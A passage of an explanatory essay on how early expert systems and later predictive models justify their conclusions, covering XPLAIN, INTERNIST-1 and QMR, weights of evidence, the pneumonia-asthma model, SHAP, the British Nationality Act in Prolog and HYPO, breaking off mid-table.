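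The simplest way to supply such answers is canned text, sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the program. This works well for a small program. But Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that the programmer has to foresee every question, and that people can change the code and the text independently, so the two can stop matching. For example, the old version of the Advisor lowered the dose if the calcium level in the blood was above 10, and used a factor of 0.75. In Swartout's later version, the threshold was 11 and the factor 0.8. A stored sentence with the old figures would have kept appearing until somebody rewrote it. The program could not have detected the mismatch, because a computer handles stored text in much the same way whatever it says.

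### How XPLAIN wrote a program and kept the reasons

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep a record of how it had done so. His system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes, of the kind that medical students learn in lectures. It recorded, for instance, that raised calcium increases the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker to set the beat. The domain principles held methods, of the kind that students pick up later on the wards. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity had three parts:

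- **Goal.** Anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale.** Some finding in the patient causes a dangerous change, and a higher level of the drug causes the same change.
- **Method.** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise keep the dose as it is.

This principle mentions neither calcium nor digitalis. XPLAIN's automatic programmer, called the Writer, filled in the details as it broke the task of giving digitalis into smaller and smaller steps. It produced the calcium check as follows:

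1. One of the smaller steps was to anticipate digitalis toxicity, so the Writer looked for a principle with a matching goal and found the one above.
2. It searched the domain model for anything that fitted the rationale. A high level of digitalis increases automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Raised calcium also increases automaticity, so it fitted. So did low potassium.
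3. It copied the method once for each match, with the particular finding and drug in place of the general terms. One copy told the program to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium was raised.
4. It then had to decide what the program should do for a patient with both findings. The domain model showed that neither finding caused the other and that their effects added up, so the program should make both reductions.
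5. It continued until every step was a basic operation such as a multiplication.

In the fourth step, the Writer required each reduction to be a multiplication by a number below 1, because subtracting a fixed amount for each finding could give a patient with several findings a negative dose. In Swartout's example, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. A second finding with the same factor would reduce the dose to 0.16, and further findings could never make it negative.

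The Writer recorded all this in the refinement structure, a tree with the general task at the top and the basic operations at the bottom. XPLAIN used this tree to answer questions. When the finished program asked for the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", the program replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity. It added that raised calcium "also causes increased automaticity" and that if it found raised calcium, it would reduce the dose, as it would for low potassium.

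XPLAIN put this reply together from the record. The first part is the goal one level up in the tree, the second is the principle's rationale with calcium in place of "some finding", and the last is the filled-in method. The "also" and the comparison with potassium appear because the user had just asked the same question about potassium, and the program kept track of its earlier explanations. Swartout also marked steps that would interest only a programmer, and the program left them out when the user was a doctor.

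The old Advisor answered the same question by saying that it was checking the sensitivity due to calcium, as part of checking sensitivities, which was a step in beginning therapy. The new answer clearly contains more medical information, but Swartout did not test whether it helped doctors make better decisions. The later experiments that compared traces with justifications bear on that question.

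Unlike canned text, XPLAIN's answer was also tied to the code. The Writer had used the fact about automaticity to produce the calcium check, so if a cardiologist corrected that fact and reran the Writer, the check and its justification would change together. An auditor could find the reason's source in the domain model and see what else depended on it.

However, the domain model recorded only which things caused which, not how strongly, so the Writer had to ask the developer for any number of that kind. XPLAIN could therefore justify lowering the dose when calcium was high, but it could not show from its causal model why the factor should be 0.8 rather than 0.7. A doctor might well want to know the reason, because the drug's helpful and poisonous doses lie close together.

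The program also couldn't indicate how closely doctors needed to follow its advice. Swartout imagines it recommending, at eleven at night, that a patient receive the next dose in three hours. A doctor who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at two in the morning. But digitalis leaves the body slowly, so giving the dose a few hours earlier or later would make little difference.

At the University of Southern California, Swartout and his colleagues, among them Robert Neches and Johanna Moore, extended the idea in the Explainable Expert Systems project. They kept the automatic programmer and its record, and added definitions of terms as a separate kind of knowledge. Trials of the Digitalis Advisor had already shown that users needed such definitions. One user, asked to enter whether kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" meant stable and normal or just unchanging.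 XPLAIN could not answer such questions.

Moore's explanation program planned each reply as a series of steps towards a purpose, such as persuading the user to accept a recommendation, and stored the plan. If the user didn't understand the reply, the program could consult the plan and try another approach, instead of repeating itself or moving up one more level, as MYCIN did. Clancey later cited this work when he admitted that his own analysis had ignored how two people negotiate an explanation.

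### Fitting the explanation to the reader

A program that records its reasons in detail may produce far more explanation than users want. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that selected which steps to mention. Wallis and Shortliffe scored every concept separately for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

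By default, the program mentioned a concept if its complexity lay between the user's level and two points above it. It always mentioned the two ends of the chain. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level, however simple the concept was. Their example explains how an overactive parathyroid gland, which helps to control calcium, can cause kidney stones:

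| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Mentioned at level 3 | Mentioned at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Raised calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
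| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

A user at level 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises by two points, and the explanation adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. For a user at level 6, raised calcium in the blood would be too simple to mention, but the explanation still includes it because its importance score is 8.

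The prototype could also explain why a piece of evidence was weaker than it looked. For example, the breakdown of a fetus's red blood cells almost always raises the level of bilirubin, a yellow waste product, in the fluid around the fetus. But a high level is less certain evidence that the cells are breaking down, because the mother's blood may have got into the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. The program found these other possible causes by looking them up in its network. A certainty factor alone would have shown that the evidence was imperfect, but not what else the doctor should check.

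These explanations were only as good as the network and the scores, which the builders set by hand. A single number also describes a person's knowledge crudely, since a kidney specialist may know little about bone. Where the builders had chosen not to spell out a mechanism, the program printed a stored sentence, which reintroduced some canned text that could go out of date.

Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge a more serious fault in their kidney-stone chain. Parathyroid hormone also makes the kidneys retain calcium, which lowers the amount in the urine. They left this effect out to keep the example simple. A user who asked for full detail would see every step in the table but would not learn that one effect of the hormone works in the opposite direction.

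### What recording the reasons costs, and what it leaves open

Reasons are easiest to record while people are writing the program. When Clancey turned MYCIN into NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written the rules just to recover what each clause was for. He also warned that asking for reasons at the outset adds to the burden on experts, who must then classify their knowledge as well as supply it.

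Swartout first planned to write the reasons down by hand, because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He came to believe that most of the work was in representing the knowledge, which good explanations would need anyway. The evidence for this is limited, because XPLAIN wrote only parts of the Digitalis Advisor. It left out the routines that judged whether the drug was helping and the model of how the body gets rid of the drug. Developers could write such parts by hand, but XPLAIN could then only translate their code, as the old Advisor had done. However, developers could reuse the principle for anticipating toxicity with other drugs if they supplied a new domain model.

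The effort can be worthwhile because it exposes mistakes. When Swartout tried to include myxedema among the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis, it didn't meet the requirement that its effects add to those of the others. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, but doesn't make the heart more sensitive to it. He discovered the error only because XPLAIN required a reason. The old Advisor's trace had accurately reported the factor of 0.67 for myxedema, so checking the trace against the code would not have revealed the problem.

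But a recorded reason can also be wrong. For many years medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biological research has since discredited this explanation, although the rule still works and the phrase is still a useful reminder. If somebody had entered the explanation in XPLAIN's domain model, the system could have printed it as a justification. XPLAIN's checks would have caught a statement that conflicted with other entries in the model, but not a false one that was consistent with them.

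The words in a justification can also change meaning. As people added rules to MYCIN, the term "significant", applied to an organism, came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. In 1983 Clancey thought a more principled design would prevent this, but ten years later he regarded it as an inherent part of how people revise their descriptions of the world. A reason that was sound when written may therefore no longer fit its rule, even if nobody has edited either one.

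By then Clancey had changed his mind about justifications in general. In the 1970s the group had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand later why somebody wrote a rule and how they might improve it, but do not prove it right. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He thought the most useful record would explain what had gone wrong when people used the previous version.

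Swartout had proposed something similar for XPLAIN. An early version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one scaled the cut to how low the potassium was. A doctor returning to the program after a long absence might wonder why the cut was now smaller for a patient whose potassium was only slightly low. To answer, the system would have needed the old principle, the new one and the reason for the change, but XPLAIN discarded the old version each time the Writer ran.

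## Explaining answers that come from scores and probabilities

MYCIN and XPLAIN could answer a doctor by printing a rule or a cause. Many other diagnostic programs add up points for and against each disease and choose the one with the highest total. A total is harder to explain than a chain of rules, in which each link is a reason that a doctor can accept or reject. If the total combines forty findings, a doctor could remove almost any one of them without changing the answer. Some of the findings count against the chosen disease, and whether its total is high enough depends on the totals of the other diseases.

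### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began building INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. Their first version reasoned from causes, but they later switched to scores. According to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, they abandoned the causal version after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings.

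Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. It relied on three ratings:

- **Evoking strength** (0 to 5) is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. At 5, the finding occurs in that disease alone.
- **Frequency** (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
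- **Import** (1 to 5) is how badly the finding needs explaining, whatever the disease. A doctor can easily disregard a 1, but some diagnosis must account for a 5.

The program converted the ratings into points:

| Rating | Finding present and on the disease's list (evoking strength) | Finding on the list but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not on the list (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
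| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

This example applies the program's real entry for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, to an invented patient. A history of alcoholism adds 10 points to the disease's score, jaundice adds 4, and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin add 10. The patient's normal appetite subtracts 15, because most people with the disease lose their appetite. A swollen joint, which the disease doesn't explain, subtracts another 10 if its import is 3, bringing the total to −1.

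INTERNIST-1 could still have diagnosed alcoholic hepatitis, because its decision did not depend on the absolute score. It accepted the leading disease if that disease had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. This margin was slightly larger than the 80 points for a finding unique to one disease. Two diseases competed if the findings that one left unexplained were a subset of those the other left unexplained. Otherwise the patient might have both. A full answer to "why this disease?" would therefore have to include the scores of competitors that the doctor may never have considered.

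A printed session with INTERNIST-1 shows how much of this the user saw. The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice and an enlarged liver. The program listed the findings that its leading diagnosis explained and those it was setting aside, and showed that it was choosing between two liver diseases. After a few questions it printed "CONCLUDE" and the name of one of them, chronic active hepatitis. The printout contains no scores. In their notes on the session, the program's builders wrote that it had probably been close to this diagnosis before its first question, and that the negative answers then favoured chronic active hepatitis, but they didn't give the size of the lead. Later the program printed "CONCLUDE" again, for hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, although this time it had run out of useful questions and relaxed its criteria.

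### What the 1982 evaluation found

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They compared it with the patients' doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital and with the experts who had discussed each case for the journal. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Case discussants |
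|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program made 25 correct diagnoses and the hospital doctors made 28, a good result for such a crude method. But the team had reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, which then covered an estimated 70 to 75 per cent of the field. Ordinary patients would not have been preselected this way. The team concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

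INTERNIST-1's most frequent fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. Miller and colleagues call its handling of explanation "shallow". Once the program had accepted a disease, it attributed every finding on that disease's list to it and dropped those findings from further scoring. In one case it attributed low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. The disease's list mixed predisposing factors with effects, and the program could not tell them apart. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis when contradictory evidence turned up.

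It also counted related findings twice. People with a raised level of one form of bilirubin in the blood usually also have bilirubin in the urine, yet each finding added its full points. This favoured the most common explanation for the pair. The team proposed putting a state such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism" between the findings and the diseases, and scoring that state once.

A program that uses scores or probabilities can always print its arithmetic, but a list of points doesn't connect jaundice with the liver. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, went a little too far in considering such programs unable to explain to a physician how they had reached their conclusions. The programs they preferred reasoned through causes and left a record that a computer could turn into English.

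### Letting the doctor ask the questions

A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor translated the case into the program's vocabulary, typed it in and waited for a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed this model of diagnostic support for the poor acceptance of expert systems. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, summarises and agrees with their two objections. The model gave physicians too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case, and it made no use of their own skill in observing patients. Miller later remarked that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they face a difficult case.

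Miller, Fred Masarie and Myers had by then used the same knowledge base differently in Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer and answered within seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up which diseases resemble gout, or which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus. A doctor could also enter a few findings together and get a ranked list of possible diseases. For example, fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia produced 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining ranked first.

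Another tool in QMR worked in the opposite direction, starting from a diagnosis the doctor proposed. It listed the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings the patient lacked, and the unchecked findings worth checking next. Similarly, Lacave and Díez later asked that explanations include the findings against a conclusion and those still needed to support it. Schwartz and colleagues thought it far easier for a program to criticise a doctor's plan than to produce one.

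QMR's developers also kept better records of their sources. Myers had insisted that a finding enter a disease's list only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. From the late 1980s an editing program stored the sources for each entry and how well each one supported it. A slide in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) shows the entry for recent abdominal injury as a finding in perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. Its frequency rating is 1, meaning rare. Three of the sources report similarly low rates, with 2 cases in 46, 2 in 49 and 2 in 55. A much older series, from 1896 to 1902, attributed 67 of 230 cases to injury, which would suggest a rating of 2. An auditor could see the conflict and ask why the editors had followed the later reports. Evoking strengths rested mainly on the judgement of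 Myers and other senior clinicians, so an auditor had less to inspect.

QMR went on sale in the early 1990s and is no longer sold. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers had too little training. The program left the doctor in charge, so the doctor had to know what to ask it. When the team taught doctors at medical meetings, an hour's lecture was never enough, and the doctors had to work through problems of their own beside an experienced user.

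### Weights of evidence

Szolovits and Pauker write in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that INTERNIST's points "seemed somewhat like log odds". Under certain conditions, probability theory allows a program to add up evidence and determines how many points to add.

The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. A finding's likelihood ratio is how common the finding is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it. Bayes' rule says that each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

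odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the resulting terms weights of evidence, because they add up like weights on a scale. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients like this one have the disease. The first finding occurs in 80 per cent of people with the disease and 10 per cent of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 8. The second occurs in 30 per cent of people with the disease and 60 per cent of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5.

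| | Odds multiplied by | Bits | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | – | −3.17 | 0.11 | 10% |
| After the first finding | 8 | +3 | 0.89 | 47% |
| After the second finding | 0.5 | −1 | 0.44 | 31% |

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 24 of them have both findings. Of the 900 others, 54 have both. So 24 of the 78 patients with both findings have the disease, or about 31 per cent.

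A program can fairly easily explain in words that the first finding is strong evidence for the disease, the second is weaker evidence against it, and together they are worth +2 bits. Each finding is worth the same number of bits whatever order the doctor learns them in, but its effect in percentage points changes with the order. The first finding adds 37 points if the doctor learns it first, but about 26 if the other finding has already lowered the probability to 5 per cent. An explanation in percentages, which most people would find more natural, therefore depends on the order of the findings, even though that order may be arbitrary.

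The explanation should also include the starting odds. If only 1 per cent of patients have the disease, the same two findings leave the probability at about 4 per cent. A program that lists only the findings omits the largest number in the sum. INTERNIST-1 had no separate entry for the starting odds. Miller compares its evoking strength to a predictive value, which already depends on how common the disease is, so a program that adds several evoking strengths may count the disease's prevalence several times.

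Adding the scores is correct only if the findings are independent, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Suppose two findings each have a likelihood ratio of 8, but the second always accompanies the first, much as bilirubin in the urine usually accompanies bilirubin in the blood. Treating them as independent raises a 10 per cent probability to 88 per cent. The correct figure is 47 per cent, because the second finding adds nothing. The explanation would still look orderly, with two entries of +3 bits, each accurate for a patient who had only that finding. MYCIN's certainty factors had the same weakness.

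Dropping the independence assumption altogether is impractical. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and the program would need a probability for each combination, with and without the disease. Szolovits and Pauker recall that in 1978 they saw no option between this and assuming independence everywhere, which was "clearly wrong". In the early 1980s Gregory Cooper and Judea Pearl worked out how to calculate with networks that record only the direct links between diseases and findings. Most pairs have no direct link, so the program needs a manageable number of probabilities. The explanations are less tidy, however, because they have to include the findings the program already had. In such a network, urine bilirubin may provide 3 bits of information if nobody has tested the blood, but almost none if somebody has.

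A different difficulty arises when a patient has two diseases at once. Szolovits and Pauker imagine one disease that raises the level of some ion in the blood and another that lowers it. A patient with both may have a normal level. A program that weighs each disease separately would count the normal result as evidence against both.

### The model that rated asthma as good news

Most current medical predictors use weights derived from patient records instead of from experts like Myers. Nobody has to give a reason for a weight, and an odd one may go unnoticed.

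*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate was a neural network, whose many internal weights have no individual meaning for a reader. It had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. But another model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

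The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough that they died less often than other patients. Using a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home would have deprived patients with asthma of the care that had lowered their death rate. The team chose not to use the neural network because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they couldn't tell what similar errors it contained.

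The researchers measured accuracy on patients held back from training. This would not have exposed the fault, because those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. Patients with asthma died less often, so a model that gave them a low risk scored well. The AUC measured how well the model predicted deaths under the usual treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without that treatment, and the records included few patients who had gone without it.

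Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that people can read. It gives each input its own curve, includes terms for some pairs of inputs, and adds up the values for a given patient to get the log odds of death. Each curve works like a weight of evidence, but the program fits all the weights together, which allows for some of the overlap between them. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque models. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time a doctor could see the term, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. Deleting the term only stops the model from treating asthma as protective. Doctors still have to judge how much the risk should rise for an untreated patient with asthma.

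### Dividing the credit after the fact

When a model has no readable terms, developers often add feature attribution, a post hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the prediction. SHAP, a common form, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

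Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 10 per cent without confusion or low blood pressure, 20 per cent with either one, and 50 per cent with both. If the findings are added one at a time, the first raises the risk by 10 points and the second by 30. Averaged over both orders, each finding adds 20 points, so the chart for a patient with both shows two equal bars. The total is correct (10 + 20 + 20 = 50), but a doctor could easily take the chart to mean that the predicted risk would fall by 20 points without the low blood pressure. It would fall by 30, from 50 to 20 per cent. The chart splits the joint effect equally between the findings and doesn't show that they matter most in combination. With dozens of inputs, there are also far too many orders to try, so programs often use a sample of them, which is one reason two runs can disagree, as Martens and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

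Even the 30 points describe a change in the model's output, which may differ from the effect of treating the patient's blood pressure. An accurate attribution chart for the pneumonia network would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. An auditor comparing hundreds of charts might well have spotted the pattern and asked a lung specialist about it. A doctor with a single patient would have seen one short bar for asthma among many others. The chart would have had no bar for intensive care, because the model's inputs described patients as they arrived, before that treatment began.

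## Legal systems that explain by proof from a statute or by comparison with precedents

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children needed a justification from outside the program. A legal rule, by contrast, binds people because a legislature enacted it or a court laid it down, so a program that applies the rule can supply much of the justification by citing its source. Parliament decides whether the rule is a good one, and the official who applies it doesn't usually have to.

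Law also seemed to spare programmers the hardest part of building an expert system, which was getting experts to state their rules. Clancey had found that doctors often couldn't explain the rules they followed. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) pointed out in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that legislators write their rules down, and that where those rules don't settle a question, court decisions are on record. Judges commonly give reasons for their decisions, so programmers could use a form of explanation that lawyers already accepted.

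### A citizenship law as a program

The Act came into force on 1 January 1983 and created several new classes of citizenship. Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial College London chose it partly because it was new and court rulings had not yet complicated it. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logical rules without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules in the programming language Prolog. The group's small computer could run about 150 of them.

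Under section 1(1) of the original *British Nationality Act 1981*, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the birth, either parent is a British citizen or "settled" there. (Being settled means, roughly, living in the country with no time limit on the stay.) Slightly condensed, the translation is:

```
X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1)
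    if X was born in the UK on D
    and D is not before 1 January 1983
    and X has a qualifying parent on D

X has a qualifying parent on D
    if Z is a parent of X and Z is a British citizen on D

X has a qualifying parent on D
    if Z is a parent of X and Z is settled in the UK on D
```

Prolog works backwards from a question to the facts it needs, much as MYCIN did. A companion program called APES asked the user questions and answered WHY and HOW. In a printed session, the user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. When APES asks who Peter's father is, the user types WHY. APES replies with the whole chain of rules from "father" to "British citizen", whereas MYCIN would have moved up only one level in the chain.

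The program then confirms that Peter is a citizen. As in MYCIN, the user can type HOW to trace the answer back one step at a time. Put together, the steps make up this proof:

| Step | Ground |
|---|---|
| Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 | User's answers |
| That date is after the Act took effect | Comparison of dates |
| William is Peter's father, and so a parent | User's answer and a general rule |
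| William became a British citizen on 1 January 1983 | Section 11(1), because he held the older form of citizenship and had the right to live in the UK |
| Peter had a qualifying parent at birth | Section 1(1)(a) |
| Peter became a citizen on 3 May 1983 | Section 1(1) |
| Peter was still a citizen on 16 January 1984 | User's answers that he was alive, had not renounced citizenship and had not lost it under section 40 |

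A solicitor who doubts the result can read section 11(1) or ask to see William's papers. The proof contains no weights or probabilities. If the user's answers are true and the rules state the law correctly, Peter is a citizen.

Sergot and colleagues kept the rules close to the wording and structure of the Act, so that people could compare the two and update the program when the law changed. Section 1(1) of the amended *British Nationality Act 1981* now also covers children born in certain "qualifying territories" outside the United Kingdom. The 1983 rule does not cover these children, although its section number is still correct, so an auditor needs to know the version as well as the number, as with MYCIN's rules.

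### What a failed proof means

The program needs only one proof to conclude that someone is a citizen, but it has to try every route to citizenship and fail on each before it can conclude that they are not. The first part of the Act has six routes: birth, adoption, descent, the change of law in 1983, registration and naturalisation. A complete explanation of a refusal would give the condition that failed on each route, so it would be far longer than the explanation of a grant, though the person refused probably needs it more.

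Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, a convention called negation as failure. This works well for exceptions. Section 11(2), for example, prevents some people from becoming citizens under section 11(1), and if nothing shows that William is one of them, it is reasonable to assume he isn't. But treating unproven statements as false is safe only if the program has all the relevant rules and facts. It might fail to prove that someone is a citizen because nobody encoded the law under which they qualify, or because they don't know where a parent was born.

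Using negation as failure throughout the program would give the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Usually nobody knows who the parents are. The program would search for a qualifying parent, find none, count that failure as showing the contrary and refuse the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended.

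Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule by requiring positive evidence against the baby's citizenship. The parents' status counts against the baby only if the user can identify both parents and confirm that neither was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth. If either parent is unknown, this condition cannot prevent the baby from being a citizen.

Even then, the program has to withdraw its conclusion if the police later trace the parents and neither qualifies. The team found no provision in the Act for taking citizenship back in these circumstances, and thought the drafters had not foreseen the problem.

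### The dispute over encoding a statute

The Act uses some terms without defining them, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The designers made the program assume that such a term applied and state that assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". But if Peter's character is the only thing in dispute, the user still has to decide the whole case.

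Other choices don't show in the answer. The Act gives no date when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. Sergot and colleagues thought its wording pointed to the date of birth, but people rarely know exactly when such a baby was born, so the team used the date somebody found the baby. The program would print that date with a reference to section 1(2), so a reader would naturally assume that the Act specified it.

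A more serious simplification concerns the word "father". Under section 50(9) of the original Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child could become legitimate if the parents married later. The team left these rules out of the printed session to make it easier to follow. If William had never married Peter's mother, the simplified program would still have printed the same proof. Every step would have followed from the program's rules, but the conclusion would have been wrong unless Peter's mother qualified.

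Lawyers can also disagree about how the parts of a rule fit together, for example whether an exception at the end of a sentence applies to the whole sentence. Gardner, in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, argues that a legal reasoning program should allow for argument over a rule's logical structure and should work even when that structure is uncertain. A programmer who writes a rule in Prolog, by contrast, has to choose its structure before anyone asks the system a question.

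Philip Leith made a broader attack in 1986 and restated it in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He argues that the programmers wrongly assumed that law has a core of agreed meaning they could find and encode. In his view, lawyers work out what a law means by arguing against each other, so its meaning keeps changing with the case and the court. He imagines two opponents in front of a judge, each with a printout proving that they should win.

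His evidence includes interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure more highly than knowledge of the legal rules. One who handled licensing cases said that the courts had defined every word of the statute, and that clients with money at stake would fight over the smallest point. But barristers mostly see disputes that people couldn't settle by themselves. Many passport applicants have an undisputed birthplace and parentage, and for them an official may need only a fixed reading of section 1(1).

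Sergot and colleagues had claimed less than Leith suggests. They wrote that they had tackled only the mechanical application of rules to individual cases, not legal reasoning in general. Kowalski and Sergot's *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) goes further towards answering the objection. They suggest that a system with one fixed interpretation can help with routine administration. For testing proposed laws or advising citizens, they prefer a system that holds several interpretations, including conflicting ones. Such a system could show Peter which reading of a disputed word his citizenship depends on, by giving him a proof under each reading.

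Leith also quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to replace conventional programming languages, but that is weak evidence about whether Prolog can represent a statute. It matters more that the team tested the citizenship program on only a limited number of real and invented people. They never meant it to be a working service, and COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022) classes it as a proof of concept.

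Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, argues that people need more legal services than lawyers supply, and that logic programming could help by automating some of the reasoning. Supporters of the Rules as Code movement want governments to produce versions of their rules that computers can process. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, places such work on a spectrum, from software that helps people draft a law to automated analysis of its rules. Home Office officials who had worked on the Nationality Act already saw the use for drafting in January 1984, when the Imperial College group showed them its program. Checking the bill with such a program might have caught the missing provision for abandoned babies before it became law.

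Language models can now draft such rules much faster than a student working through a summer, but the drafting still involves the same choices. Suppose a model translates section 1(1) using the everyday meaning of "father". The rule will run, the proof will be valid and the section number will be right, so reading the proof is unlikely to expose the mistake. A tester has to run cases that a lawyer has already decided, including a child of unmarried parents and an abandoned baby, and count how often the program and the lawyer disagree. It helps to count wrongful grants and wrongful refusals separately, because a missing exception will tend to make the program grant citizenship to people who don't qualify, while a missing route will make it refuse people who do.

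### HYPO and the power pack

When a legal term is in dispute, lawyers compare the new case with cases that courts have already decided. HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, did this for American trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Their 1987 paper, *Compare and Contrast*, explains the program with a real dispute.

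Crown Industries developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of misusing its secrets to make a similar product. Crown had installed its packs in five shops and had also told Kawneer and a third party about them. One question is how much these disclosures weakened Crown's claim.

HYPO compared cases along "dimensions", each of which links certain facts to the strength of one side's position. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the company had disclosed its secret, where a higher number favours the defendant. Another was whether those outsiders had agreed to keep it. The program had 13 dimensions and 33 cases in its later form. Three cases matter most here:

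| Case | Outsiders told | Did they agree to keep the secret? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown (the new dispute) | 7 | No | – |
| *Midland-Ross* | 100 | No | Defendant |
| *Data General* | 6,000 | Yes | Company claiming the secret |

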